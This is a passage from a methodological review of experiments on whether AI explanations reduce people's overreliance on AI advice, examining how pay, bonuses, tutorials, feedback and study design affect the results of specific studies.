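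When participants state probabilities, researchers can pay them using a proper scoring rule, under which people expect to earn the most by reporting exactly what they believe. The best-known rule, the Brier score, penalises the squared distance between the stated probability and what happened. Suppose the payment is $1 minus that squared distance, and a participant believes that a loan has a 70% chance of being repaid. Reporting 70% earns 79 cents on average (0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51), while reporting 100% earns 70 cents. If the payment were instead proportional to the probability given to the true outcome, reporting 70% would earn 58 cents on average and reporting 100% would earn 70, so participants would do best to exaggerate. However, the Brier score penalises small exaggerations very little. Reporting 80% lowers the participant's expected earnings by only one cent, which few people would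 notice.

### Base pay and fairness

Researchers in the review usually gave no reason for their base pay. A few referred to the minimum wage or the platform's recommendation, and some ran a pilot study to estimate how long the task would take. The estimate matters because most crowdworkers earn a fixed amount per task. If everyone in the example above received $2, the person who accepts every answer would earn $24 an hour, and the person who checks would earn $8. Unless researchers adjust the payment, participants who see explanations also earn less per hour than those who don't, because explanations take time to read.

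Bonuses make pay less predictable, and some of the resulting differences in pay have nothing to do with effort. If an explanation helps, participants randomly assigned to work without it will earn smaller bonuses. It is therefore fairer to set base pay that is adequate without the bonus.

Some researchers go further and pay everyone the full bonus. In one study, the researchers told participants that at least the top half would receive $2 for thorough work, then paid it to everyone. That promise was literally true. A false promise would be more of a problem, because crowdworkers take part in many studies, and those who learn that bonuses don't depend on their answers have less reason to try in the next one.

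### When checking an AI's answer is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, proposed that people weigh the time and concentration it takes to check an AI's answer against the better chance of being right, though not always consciously. People will tend to accept the answer unchecked if checking is hard or if being right is worth little to them. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking easier.

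Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, expressed a similar idea as a formula. Suppose a right answer earns r, a wrong one costs l, and solving the task yourself takes effort worth c to you. If the AI is right with probability a, accepting its answer earns ar − (1 − a)l on average. If you are right with probability h, solving the task earns hr − (1 − h)l − c. Accepting is at least as good whenever

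a ≥ h − c/(r + l)

For example, suppose a right answer earns 6 cents (r), a wrong one loses nothing (l), and avoiding the effort of working out an answer is worth 1 cent to the participant (c). Then c/(r + l) is about 0.17, so it makes sense for the participant to accept the AI's answer even if their own would be 16 percentage points more likely to be right. Some of the overreliance in low-paid studies may therefore be a sensible response to the pay.

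The account also implies that an explanation's effect can rise and then fall as pay increases. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and checking always reveals the truth, so checking raises accuracy by 20 points. Suppose also that checking takes 30 cents' worth of effort without an explanation and 5 cents' worth with one. If a correct answer earns 1 cent, checking gains 0.2 cents on average, so nobody checks. At 50 cents it gains 10 cents, so only people with the explanation check. At $2 it gains 40 cents, so everyone checks. The explanation would have a large effect on overreliance at 50 cents and none at 1 cent or $2. Real people also like to be right, so some will check even for a cent, but two teams could still get different results from the same explanation only because they paid differently.

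### Explanations and bonuses in mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with mazes. Participants had to decide which of four exits could be reached from the start, and a simulated AI suggested one. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze as an explanation. When the suggestion was wrong, this path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it closely could see the mistake.

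In the first experiment, 340 Prolific workers each received a flat $4 for about 20 minutes. Half saw only the AI's suggestion and half also saw the highlighted path. The mazes were easy (10 by 10 squares), medium (25 by 25) or hard (50 by 50), and the AI was right in 80% of them. Explanations reduced overreliance in the hard mazes but did not clearly reduce it in the easy or medium ones.

This fits the account, since tracing a highlighted path saves much more work in a large maze than in a small one. The evidence that the effect depended on difficulty is weaker. On the statistical model's scale, the estimated reductions were 0.16 in easy mazes, 0.92 in medium ones and 1.74 in hard ones. But the 95% interval for medium mazes ran from −0.31 to 2.08, which includes the estimate for hard mazes. Vasconcelos and colleagues reported the effect of explanations at each difficulty level, but no test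 of whether these effects differed.

Two further experiments changed how easy the explanation was to use. Written directions, such as "left, up, right", led to more overreliance than highlighted paths in medium and hard mazes, and were no better than no explanation in exploratory analyses. None of the 15 people who saw paths that turned blue after crossing a wall accepted a wrong answer. Such an explanation is hardly realistic, but the result shows that people will reject the AI's answer if they can see at a glance that it is wrong. Most explanations, including the feature lists that the fraud analysts saw, don't make errors visible in this way.

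The fourth experiment varied pay. All 114 participants worked on hard mazes, and half of them saw highlighted paths. Everyone earned 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other, in random order. Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that both the higher bonus and the explanations would reduce overreliance. The results supported both predictions.

The researchers tested their predictions about pay and about explanations in two separate models. They did not report a test of the interaction, which would show whether the effect of explanations differed between 1 cent and 50 cents. They could estimate this from their data, because the experiment included all four combinations of pay and explanation. The published results show that a bonus can reduce overreliance, but not that it changes how much an explanation helps.

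The comparison between the two bonuses may also overstate the effect of pay. Participants could earn up to $4 for the eight mazes in the high-bonus half and 8 cents for the eight in the low-bonus half. Someone who has just earned 50 cents a maze may well stop trying when the rate drops to 1 cent. The researchers wanted this contrast because people judge a payment partly by comparing it with others. But most studies pay a single rate, and people who earned 1 cent a maze throughout might have tried harder than these participants did in their low-bonus half.

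### A bonus for checking facts

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind came closer to testing whether pay changes how much people benefit from an AI's help in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). Participants recruited through Prolific judged whether sentences written by the chatbot Gemini were factually accurate. The comparison covers the 280 sentences about which an AI fact-checker was least confident. Some participants worked without the fact-checker, others saw the search results and quotations it had found, and another group also saw its reasoning and verdicts.

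The researchers ran each of these versions with and without a bonus. Participants in the bonus groups could double their pay for the hour if they rated at least six sentences and were right on at least 80%.

Without the bonus, people were right 67.3% of the time on their own and 73.3% of the time with the search results and quotations, a significant difference of 6 points. With the bonus, they were right 68.9% and 72.4% of the time, and the 3.5-point difference was not significant. Jain and colleagues concluded that the bonus had reduced the benefit of the help. This is possible, since a person with more reason to search carefully needs someone else's search results less.

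But as in the comparison of journalists and crowdworkers, separate significance tests don't show that the two benefits differ. On the log-odds scale, the published estimates of the benefit are 0.308 without the bonus (standard error 0.136) and 0.130 with it (standard error 0.138). The difference is 0.178 with a standard error of about 0.19, and a rough test gives a p-value of about 0.36. The bonus groups that received help also worked a week later than the others, so something other than pay may have changed. The study would have needed about 10,000 independent ratings in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2.5 points between the two benefits.

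The bonus seemed to help unaided participants with the sentences that the AI got wrong, which were also harder for people. Their accuracy on these rose from 61.4% to 67.1% (p = 0.049). But unlike in the mazes, the bonus didn't reduce overreliance among people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts, which is the version most like an explanation. Even with the bonus, they did significantly worse on these sentences than people who worked alone.

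The form of the bonus may be one reason. Unaided raters in an earlier round had averaged 75% across all kinds of sentences, so many people would have needed luck to reach 80%. Someone who is right 70% of the time has a 42% chance of reaching the threshold on six ratings but only a 24% chance on twenty, so they do better by rating few sentences rather than many. A few more correct answers also often make no difference to their pay. Paying for each correct answer would have rewarded every improvement, but the reward for checking one more sentence would have been small.

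As in the lung-cancer study, none of these comparisons isolates the effect of the explanations, because the group without help saw neither the explanations nor the AI's verdicts.

### Paying people to solve the task themselves

In the remaining experiments, participants saw an AI's advice without any explanation. These experiments are relevant to explanation studies because participants in both have to decide whether to accept an AI's answer.

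Holstein and colleagues tested whether a bonus for independent work would reduce reliance on the AI. They asked 180 Prolific workers to sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as animals and vehicles. For each photograph, participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and could accept the answer or go to another screen and choose a category themselves. They had five minutes for up to 30 photographs. One group earned 6 pence for every correct answer, whether they had accepted it or chosen it. Another earned 3 pence for every correct answer and 3 more if they had chosen it themselves. A third earned 3 pence for every correct answer and 6 more if they had chosen it themselves when the AI's confidence was low.

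Participants accepted the AI's answer for 50.5% of the photographs without a bonus for independent work, 13.0% when the bonus applied to every photograph, and 19.9% when it applied only to those where the AI's answer was uncertain. These figures include both correct and incorrect answers, so they measure overall reliance rather than overreliance.

People also turned down good advice. On photographs where the AI usually did better than people, acceptance fell from 73.4% to 29.7% with the general bonus and to 52.3% with the targeted one. On photographs where people usually did better, acceptance started much lower, at 22.1%, and fell to 15.4% and 13.1% respectively.

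Surprisingly, accuracy on the photographs where the AI did better still rose slightly in both bonus groups, probably in part because many participants were still using the AI. Under the general bonus, accepting the AI's correct answer earned 3 pence, while going to the next screen and choosing the same answer earned 6. Participants in this group went to the second screen and then gave the AI's answer at a rate of 45.4%, compared with 17.3% in the group without a bonus. Some must have reached the same answer on their own, but others told the researchers that they had done it for the money. The drop from 50.5% to 13.0% therefore overstates how much less people relied on the AI.

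Overall accuracy hardly changed: it was 64.3% without the bonus, 63.2% with the general bonus and 65.3% with the targeted one. Holstein and colleagues report that both differences are highly significant, but this is hard to reconcile with their sample size. They describe the differences as about a tenth of a standard deviation, which with 60 people per group should give t-statistics of about 0.5 in magnitude, yet the published values are −6.0 and 5.0. The researchers gave more weight to participants with more precise results, and the test may have treated these weights as thousands of extra participants. The claim that targeted bonuses improve performance is therefore doubtful. The fall in acceptance, however, is more than 1.3 standard deviations in both bonus groups, so it would be significant in any reasonable analysis.

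The bonus in this experiment also put much of a participant's income at risk. The base payment was £1 for a median of 12 minutes, or £5 an hour. The average bonus of 81 pence raised this to about £9 an hour, which the researchers note is above the rate Prolific recommends. Someone who found the photographs very difficult would have earned much less, even if they worked just as hard.

### Higher stakes and a more serious disease

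*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) combined money with a medical story to increase the stakes. Prolific workers diagnosed a bone disease in pictures of imaginary creatures made of blocks, using symptoms they had learned in a tutorial. They judged each of 40 pictures alone and then again with an AI's diagnosis, which was right for 28 (70%).

In the low-stakes group, the disease was mild and participants could earn a bonus of £1.50. In the high-stakes group, the disease was life-threatening, treatment was invasive, and the bonus was £4.50. Johnson expected higher stakes to make people more careful and reduce overreliance on the AI. People in the high-stakes group did take longer over their diagnoses when they had the AI's help, but they were no more accurate and they overrelied on it significantly more.

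The money alone should have discouraged them from always agreeing with the AI. In the low-stakes group, the bonus shrank once accuracy fell below 75% and disappeared at 60%, so someone who accepted every diagnosis would have earned about £1. In the high-stakes group, it shrank below 90% and disappeared at 75%, so the same person would have earned nothing. The groups therefore differed in the size of the bonus, the accuracy it required and the seriousness of the disease, and the experiment can't show which mattered. Johnson suggests that people who felt unsure of their own judgement may have deferred to the AI under pressure. The high threshold might also have led some participants to give up on the bonus.

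Post-treatment bias is another possible explanation. Johnson started with 60 participants and excluded seven for low engagement and one because of corrupted data, which left 24 in the low-stakes group and 28 in the high-stakes group. If the groups were equal at the start, six of the exclusions came from the low-stakes group and two from the high-stakes group. Removing more careless people from the low-stakes group would make the high-stakes group look worse by comparison, and with so few participants, a handful of exclusions could account for much of the difference.

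Everyone eventually received the full £4.50, and Johnson explained the deception afterwards. This was fair, particularly because the high-stakes group had a much harder target.

### Pay and the option to say "I don't know"

Most studies force participants to choose an answer, so they can't show whether people know when not to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) let participants decline. Its five experiments, with 3,132 people in total, asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a football team's uniform. The researchers chose questions and a language model so that the model's advice was nearly always wrong, although leading models answered several of the questions correctly. Accepting the advice was therefore almost always overreliance.

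Three of the experiments also varied the stakes. Some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know", and others had no money at stake. People with access to the AI could ask for its advice on any question in Studies 2 and 3, and saw the advice automatically in Study 4.

| | No AI, no stakes | No AI, stakes | AI, no stakes | AI, stakes |
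|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know", Study 2 | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| "I don't know", Study 3 | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| "I don't know", Study 4 | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |
| Correct, Study 2 | 28% | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| Correct, Study 3 | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| Correct, Study 4 | 27% | 27% | 7% | 14% |

Access to the AI almost eliminated "I don't know" answers, and monetary stakes increased them only slightly. In Studies 3 and 4, where every question came with a reminder of the payment rule, stakes increased "I don't know" answers among people with the AI by about 6 points. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that stakes would affect people with the AI less than people without it, but the interaction was not significant in any of the three experiments.

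In Studies 3 and 4, stakes raised the share of correct answers among people with the AI but not among those without it. The difference between these effects was significant in both studies (p = 0.03 and p = 0.01), but not in Study 2. People also asked for advice less often when money was at stake (in Study 3, on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3). This suggests that some people could answer correctly by themselves but, without stakes, followed the AI's wrong advice or did not try. These analyses were exploratory, but finding the same result in two studies makes them more convincing.

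Participants with the AI answered far too many questions that they would have done better to decline. In Study 3, those with money at stake were right on 16% of the questions, wrong on about 76% and declined the rest. Each right answer earned 10 cents and each wrong one carried a 10-cent penalty, so they lost an average of 6 cents per question, or 36 cents over the whole task. Base pay was only 30 pence, so these losses would have taken most of what participants earned if the researchers had deducted them.

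In Study 2, people with the AI and money at stake probably didn't expect to lose. They rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average, and under this payment rule answering is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. Their answers made sense given their mistaken beliefs. Higher pay gives people a reason to act on doubts they already have or to look for new ones. If they have no doubts and can't easily find out that the AI is wrong, higher pay won't help them much.

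People did much better when they were paid for correct answers and also learned whether their answers were right. In the third experiment of *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), 450 people answered reasoning questions and could consult a chatbot that was sometimes wrong. One group received 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each correct answer, and found out immediately after each question whether they had been right. When people in this group consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the group without pay or feedback. They also followed correct advice slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%).

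This result is better than that of the photograph experiment, where people rejected good advice as well as bad. But Shaw and Nave introduced pay and feedback together, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from pay. People can learn from feedback, but not from pay, that the chatbot makes mistakes.

### Why pay sometimes makes no difference

The largest of these experiments found no effect of pay. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, recruited 1,994 Mechanical Turk workers to predict whether people at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again. Participants made a prediction, saw the model's prediction without an explanation, and could then change their own. All of them received $1.50, and a randomly chosen group also earned 10 cents for each correct final prediction, up to $4 for 40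 predictions.

The bonus did not significantly change how often people agreed with the model (p = 0.30), how often they switched to its answer after disagreeing (p = 0.11), or how much they said they trusted it (p = 0.92). It also did not significantly change how they responded to information about the model's accuracy, the main subject of the experiment. With about 1,000 people at each level of pay, the study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as an eighth of a standard deviation, so this bonus is unlikely to have an important effect on overall agreement. The researchers add that much higher stakes, such as a doctor's life-or-death decisions, might still matter.

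This result is compatible with the maze experiments for two reasons. First, agreement and overreliance are different measures. If a bonus makes people reject more wrong answers and accept more right ones, as in the experiment with feedback, their decisions improve but overall agreement may stay the same. Second, effort helps in a maze but may not help much in predicting romance. People can check the AI's answer to a maze by tracing the path carefully, but they can't work out for certain whether two strangers liked each other. Holstein and colleagues cite earlier crowdwork research by Ho and colleagues, which found that performance bonuses improved quality only on tasks where extra effort produces better work.

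In a pilot for *ChatBench* (2025), a study of people answering questions with chatbots, average accuracy on mathematics problems was higher with a small bonus in 19 of 27 comparisons. The improvement was slight, and the researchers worried that a bonus would also tempt people to look up answers elsewhere. They found little sign of this. In 63 of the 66 cases where people corrected a wrong answer after using the chatbot, the new answer matched the chatbot's. The risk is greater in a study of explanations, where a participant who finds the answer on another website no longer needs the explanation.

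After their first experiment, Yin and colleagues stopped offering bonuses and paid everyone a flat rate. This was reasonable because their later experiments used the same task. It would be a mistake in a study where the explanation lets people catch the AI's errors, because a flat rate may give participants too little reason to look for them. Researchers can test whether it does by running a pilot with two levels of pay, each with and without the explanation, and measuring how long people spend on the cases the AI gets wrong.

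## Experiments on instruction, practice and feedback

A bonus can motivate participants to study an explanation more closely, but understanding it depends on training. This training ranges from a single page of instructions to 20 practice cases with feedback after each one.

### Four things participants can learn

Researchers use "training" for at least four kinds of learning. Participants may learn how to use the interface, how to read the explanation, how to judge the subject matter, or when the model tends to be wrong. Each kind of learning can increase the effect of an explanation, hide it, or produce a similar effect without the explanation.

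Explanations usually make the interface more complicated. If the tutorial is too short, participants who see explanations spend the first few cases working out where to look, which can hide a real benefit. Giving only that group a longer tutorial can make explanations look more helpful than they are, because the group also gets more practice at the task. This may have happened in Zimmermann and colleagues' feature-visualisation study, where only crowdworkers with reference images had to repeat the practice trials until they got a block completely right.

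Teaching participants to read an explanation can increase its effect, since people who misread it can't benefit much. But this teaching requires worked examples, which usually include the right answers. Participants who study ten solved cases may improve because they saw the solutions, whether or not explanations accompanied them. The comparison group should therefore study the same ten solved cases.

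Training participants in the subject may give them the knowledge they need to check the AI's answer, or it may make them so good at the task that they no longer need an explanation. An explanation can also teach the subject. If it tells participants that fake hotel reviews rarely describe the room's layout, they might have learned just as much from a printed sheet of tips.

Researchers have several ways to teach people when a model errs. Chiang and Yin (2022), in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*, studied lessons about machine learning, and *To Err Is AI!* (2024) used a debugging exercise. Participants can also learn from the model's mistakes in practice cases, but a short practice phase may not contain any. If a model is right 90% of the time, about 35% of participants who see ten randomly chosen cases will see no mistake. People who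 do learn where the model fails may overrely on it less even without an explanation, so an explanation has less overreliance to reduce. If only the explanation group gets this training, researchers can mistake the training's effect for the explanation's.

### Tutorials for spotting fake hotel reviews

Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, tested tutorials in three experiments, each with 480 Mechanical Turk workers in six groups of 80. Participants had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fakes written by people who had only imagined their stay. A simple model that adds up a weight for each word classified 86% of the reviews correctly. In this model, "Chicago" counted as a sign of a fake, probably because people who imagine a stay tend to name the city instead of specific places.

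In the first experiment, one group had no training. Another read guidelines drawn from scientific papers (for example, that fake reviews contain more superlatives) and had to wait 30 seconds before continuing. Three groups worked through ten example reviews, chosen differently for each group. After judging each example, participants saw the correct answer, the model's answer and the ten words that had most influenced it, for at least ten seconds. The last group got both the guidelines and the examples. Everyone then judged 20 new reviews without help and earned $2.50 plus 5 cents per correct answer.

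Trained participants were correct about 60% of the time. All five tutorial groups did better than the group without training, but the difference was significant only for the guidelines (p = 0.02) and the randomly chosen examples (p = 0.007). Differences between groups accounted for 3.3% of the variation in scores. If scores varied about as much as chance alone would produce, this corresponds to a gain of roughly 5 percentage points.

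No tutorial was significantly better than another, so half a minute of guidelines may have been as useful as ten examples with explanations. The examples came with correct answers, and no group saw them without the highlighted words, so we can't tell whether the model's explanations contributed to the gain. When Lai and colleagues tried the tutorials on 16 graduate students in person, 7 of the 12 who saw examples mainly memorised words or matched patterns. The model had classified all ten examples correctly, so participants couldn't learn from them when to doubt the model.

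In the second experiment, everyone received the combined tutorial, and the groups differed in the help they had with the new reviews. Accuracy was again about 60% without help. Highlighting the important words in a single colour did not improve it significantly. Highlighting them in red or green, according to whether they suggested a fake or a genuine review, raised it above 70%. Adding the model's answer produced no significant further gain. That makes sense, because the model probably calls a review with mostly red words fake, so the colours already come close to giving away its answer. Some of the ten-point gain may come from participants following that answer.

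The third experiment compared trained and untrained people who saw one of three kinds of highlights. Training improved accuracy, but everyone had highlights during the test, so the experiment can't show whether training changes the effect of highlights. That would require testing both trained and untrained people with and without highlights. All four combinations occur across the three experiments, but no single experiment includes them all. An experiment with 80 people in each combination could have detected a difference of about 7 points between the effects of highlights on trained and untrained people.

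### Outcome feedback on Mechanical Turk and Prolific

Participants can keep learning after the tutorial if they are told the true answer after each test case. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, compared this feedback with explanations. They ran the experiment once with 800 Mechanical Turk workers and once with 711 Prolific workers.

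Participants estimated how likely couples from a speed-dating event were to want a second date. They judged 12 couples alone, then went through the same couples again with an AI's estimate and could revise their own. The first two couples were for practice. Some participants saw no explanation, some saw a chart of the features that mattered most to the model overall, and some saw a chart for each couple. After each revised estimate, half of each group learned what the couple had decided.

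Ahn and colleagues measured trust by how far people moved towards the AI:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Someone who starts at 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and ends at 50% has a weight of 0.5. The table gives effects in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Each effect estimate is the midpoint of its published interval.

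| Effect | Mechanical Turk | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback on trust | 0.30 (0.16 to 0.44) | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.44) |
| Overall chart on trust | 0.15 (0.01 to 0.29) | 0.09 (−0.08 to 0.26) |
| Chart for each couple on trust | 0.13 (0.00 to 0.27) | 0.14 (−0.03 to 0.30) |
| Feedback on accuracy | 0.16 (0.06 to 0.27) | 0.05 (−0.06 to 0.17) |

Feedback clearly increased trust in both runs. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in either run, and Ahn and colleagues concluded that explanations did not reliably increase trust. That conclusion may be slightly too pessimistic, because combining the two runs gives a statistically significant effect on trust of about 0.13 for each kind of chart, though this is less than half the effect of feedback. However, the researchers also found that the results for explanations depended on which cases they excluded because the participant's first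 estimate was already close to the AI's.

Feedback significantly improved accuracy only on Mechanical Turk. The estimated effects of feedback on the two platforms differ by 0.11, with a standard error of about 0.08, so chance could easily have produced the gap. The runs also differed in interface, base pay and screening questions, so even a clear disagreement would not have shown whether the platform was responsible.

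Both runs used the same couples, so their agreement doesn't show that feedback would increase trust with other cases. People will probably trust an AI more after watching it do well and less after watching it do badly. This model was about 79% accurate overall, so it would get six or fewer of ten random cases right about one time in seven, and feedback on a selection like that might have reduced trust.

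Some of the extra "trust" also came from people moving past the AI's estimate, which they did in 21.3% of cases with feedback, up from 8.5%. Someone who starts at 40%, sees 60% and ends at 80% has a weight of 2, which counts as more trust than accepting the AI's answer. People also moved away from the AI's estimate more often with feedback, in 6.6% of cases, up from 3.2%. The main measure of accuracy, absolute error, rewards exaggerated estimates because it isn't a proper scoring rule. Feedback may therefore have made people bolder as well as better informed.

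In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin found that without feedback on a model's performance, people judge it partly by how often it agrees with them on cases they feel sure about. This could work well for an expert, but a confident novice may reject a good model or trust a bad one.

Feedback can also hide the effect of explanations by teaching the comparison group. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), participants in all four groups learned the true value and the AI's prediction after each of their own predictions. One group saw no explanations, one saw feature-importance scores, and the other two each saw a different kind of counterfactual, which describes how a case would have to change for the model to give a different answer. Only counterfactuals that gave a range of values, instead of a single value, led to significantly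 better understanding than no explanation. The other explanations may have been unhelpful, or people may have learned the same things from the feedback. Repeating the experiment without feedback would help distinguish these possibilities.

### Was the explanation uninformative or misread?

None of the participants in the speed-dating experiments reported difficulty understanding the AI system. This is weak evidence that they read the charts correctly, because people who misread a chart usually don't know it. In interviews for *Explanation Navigator*, nine people without training in machine learning examined explanations of an AI's score for a credit-limit application. They mostly understood what the explanations contained, but when asked for information the explanations didn't contain, they tended to make it up. For instance, all nine looked at curves showing how the score would change if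 one feature changed, and took a curve's steepness or shape as a measure of how much that feature had mattered to the current score.

Giving users more explanations did not reliably correct these mistakes. Some users kept relying on the explanation they liked best and treated the others as confirmation. The researchers therefore built a chatbot that tells users when an explanation can't answer their question, and why, and then shows them one that can.

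They tested the chatbot with 320 Prolific workers and kept 316 after attention checks. Participants saw either a feature-importance list or the curves. Some had only a short note on what the explanation meant, others used a restricted chatbot that pointed out misreadings but didn't offer another explanation, and the rest used the full version. The chatbot users had to ask at least five questions about each of two sample applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. For six of these questions, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation".

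| Training | List: answerable questions | List: unanswerable questions | Curves: unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short note only | 67.6% | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Restricted chatbot | 79.2% | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Full chatbot | 80.4% | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Participants did better on the answerable questions as well as the unanswerable ones, so they were not just choosing "cannot tell" more often, which would have lowered their scores on the answerable questions. Extra time may explain part of the gain over the short note, since chatbot users spent about 16 minutes on the study and the others about 10. It can't explain the advantage of the full chatbot over the restricted one, because those two groups took almost the same time. The groups did not differ significantly in how easy they rated the explanations to understand, so the ratings would not have revealed the misreadings.

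This experiment shows that about seven minutes of conversation can correct many misreadings, at least for new applicants with the same kind of explanation. It didn't measure whether people who read an explanation correctly also make better decisions. To find out why an explanation failed, researchers would need to teach some participants to read it, then test them on the decision with and without the explanation.

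Suppose people judge 65% of loans correctly whether or not they have an explanation. If a lesson on how to read the explanation raises this to 72% only for people who have it, they had probably been misreading it. If the lesson raises accuracy to 72% in both groups, it taught people about loans and the explanation still adds nothing. If people now read the explanation correctly but accuracy stays at 65%, the explanation probably contains little that helps them judge loans.

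Few of the failures in earlier experiments can be diagnosed this way. The fraud analysts did no better with feature lists than with the score alone, but nobody tested whether they read the lists correctly. Misreading is a serious possibility even among specialists, since in Kaur and colleagues' survey very few people with machine-learning experience fully understood such charts. An explanation that people misread has still failed, because most users will never get a lesson, but a company can fix a misleading chart or teach its staff to read it, whereas it should probably drop an uninformative one.

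### Practice and test puzzles in chess

An explanation can help people while it is on the screen or teach them something they can use later. *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024) recommends experiments that test whether people's independent performance improves. A chess experiment shows how much the two effects can differ.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, gave Mechanical Turk workers up to ten practice chess puzzles and five test puzzles about two tactics, one of which was the fork, where a single piece attacks two others at once. During practice, but not in the test, an AI recommended the best move after a mistake. One group saw only the recommendation. Another also saw an empty explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and another saw an informative one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn".

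The score for each puzzle was 1/√(moves × seconds), so two correct moves in 30 seconds would score 0.129.

| Group | Practice | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Empty explanation | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Informative explanation | 0.126 | 0.129 |

On the practice puzzles, the group with empty explanations had the highest average and did significantly better than the group with none. On the test, the group with empty explanations had the lowest average, and the group with informative explanations did significantly better (p = 0.02). If the experiment had ended after the practice puzzles, the researchers might have recommended the empty explanations.

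The separate test supports the conclusion that people learned more from informative explanations than from empty ones. It doesn't show that people given informative explanations learned more than those who saw only the recommended moves, because that difference was not significant. Moreover, people learned about chess rather than about the AI. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, and a chess book could have taught the same tactics.

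Heavy filtering makes even the significant result less certain. Shymanski and colleagues removed attempts that were incomplete, took more than five minutes or contained more than ten mistakes. This left 208 of 371 test attempts, but 933 of 959 practice attempts. They kept almost equal shares of test attempts in the three groups (56% to 57%), which is reassuring but doesn't rule out post-treatment bias. For example, an informative explanation might turn a failed attempt into a slow success, which would enter the analysis and lower that group's average.

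### When one person sees several conditions

Researchers can avoid some differences between groups by testing each person both with and without an explanation. But the first test can affect the second, because people may improve with practice, get tired or remember what an explanation taught them.

Suppose an explanation adds 8 points to accuracy while people can see it. Practice adds 5 points in the second half of the session, and people who started with the explanation keep 4 of its 8 points after it disappears. If everyone works without the explanation first, its apparent effect is 8 + 5 = 13 points. If everyone works with it first, the apparent effect is 8 − 5 − 4 = −1. Assigning half of the participants to each order gives an average effect of 6 points. Averaging cancels the practice effect but not the carry-over, so the explanation still looks 2 points less useful than it is.

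A fixed order is therefore risky. In *Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025), HR managers rated a recruiting system first without explanations and then with one of three kinds of explanation. Ratings rose modestly, mainly among managers with at least moderate AI literacy, but familiarity with the system could have contributed. A comparison group that rated the system twice without explanations would have shown how much. The study measured the managers' AI literacy but didn't try to improve it, so it can't show that a course in AI would make explanations more useful to them.

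Separate groups avoid carry-over between conditions. Lai and colleagues used them for this reason, noting that exposure to a tutorial "cannot be undone". But separate groups need more participants. If people's scores in the two conditions have a correlation of 0.5, 50 people who see both conditions provide as precise an estimate as 200 people split into two groups. In the example above, though, the estimate from people who see both conditions would still be off by 2 points, however many took part. Researchers who study specialists often have to show everyone both conditions anyway, because a company's three fraud analysts, for example, are too few to split into useful groups.

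A mixed design can measure the carry-over rather than just avoid it. Bin Rawshan and colleagues used one, giving each group a single kind of explanation, or none, and hiding the scores in half of the test cases. Comparing the two sets of cases shows how much it helps to have the scores on the screen. Comparing the cases without scores with the results of people who never had any shows what people learned and kept, which the first comparison alone would miss.

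### Ten minutes of practice and months of use

These experiments were short. Sessions lasted about 14 minutes on average in the chatbot experiment and a median of about 12 minutes in Baer and colleagues' experiment with curves and coloured bands, and Lai and colleagues designed theirs to last no more than 30 minutes. None followed people using an explanation at work for weeks or months, so they can't show whether the effects last.

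Baer and colleagues' results suggest that the length of practice within a session can matter. Participants had 20 practice trials with feedback. In the group whose coloured bands were exactly right, cumulative accuracy was clearly above chance by the seventh trial. In the group whose bands were 85% correct, it was never clearly above chance during practice, but accuracy in the test was. Some participants may still have been learning when practice ended, so longer practice might have reduced the gap between the two groups. It might not have helped everyone, though, since even with exact bands only 14 of 51 people could correctly describe the pattern that the simulated AI used.

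Over several months, confusion about the interface should mostly disappear, so short studies would underestimate how useful complicated explanations are. Users may also learn the subject from the explanations and stop needing them, so an explanation that helps a new employee could slow down the same person a year later. It's harder to predict whether users will stop misreading charts, but Kaur and colleagues' survey suggests that experience without correction is not enough.

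Employees may take longer than experiment participants to learn when a model errs, because they often lack the immediate feedback that participants often get. A bank may not learn for years whether a borrower will repay, and a fraud analyst who blocks a purchase may never find out whether it was legitimate. But employees see many more cases. An analyst who reviews 50 purchases a day with a model that is 90% accurate will encounter about 100 of its errors in 20 working days, though they can learn only from the errors they find out about.

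A company could measure these changes by randomly giving explanations to half of its new employees and comparing the two groups in their first week and again after three months. The other half would have to go without explanations for the full three months, so that the researchers could tell whether the first group improved because of the explanations or because of time on the job. The researchers should also record how often employees open the explanations, since an effect that fades could mean that employees have learned all they can from the explanations or that they have stopped opening them.

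## What attention and comprehension checks detect

Practice and feedback help only participants who are paying attention. Researchers can check for attention in several ways, but most checks detect only one kind of lapse, such as missing an instruction or leaving the page. Participants can pass every check and still ignore the explanation, and some who take the task seriously can fail one.

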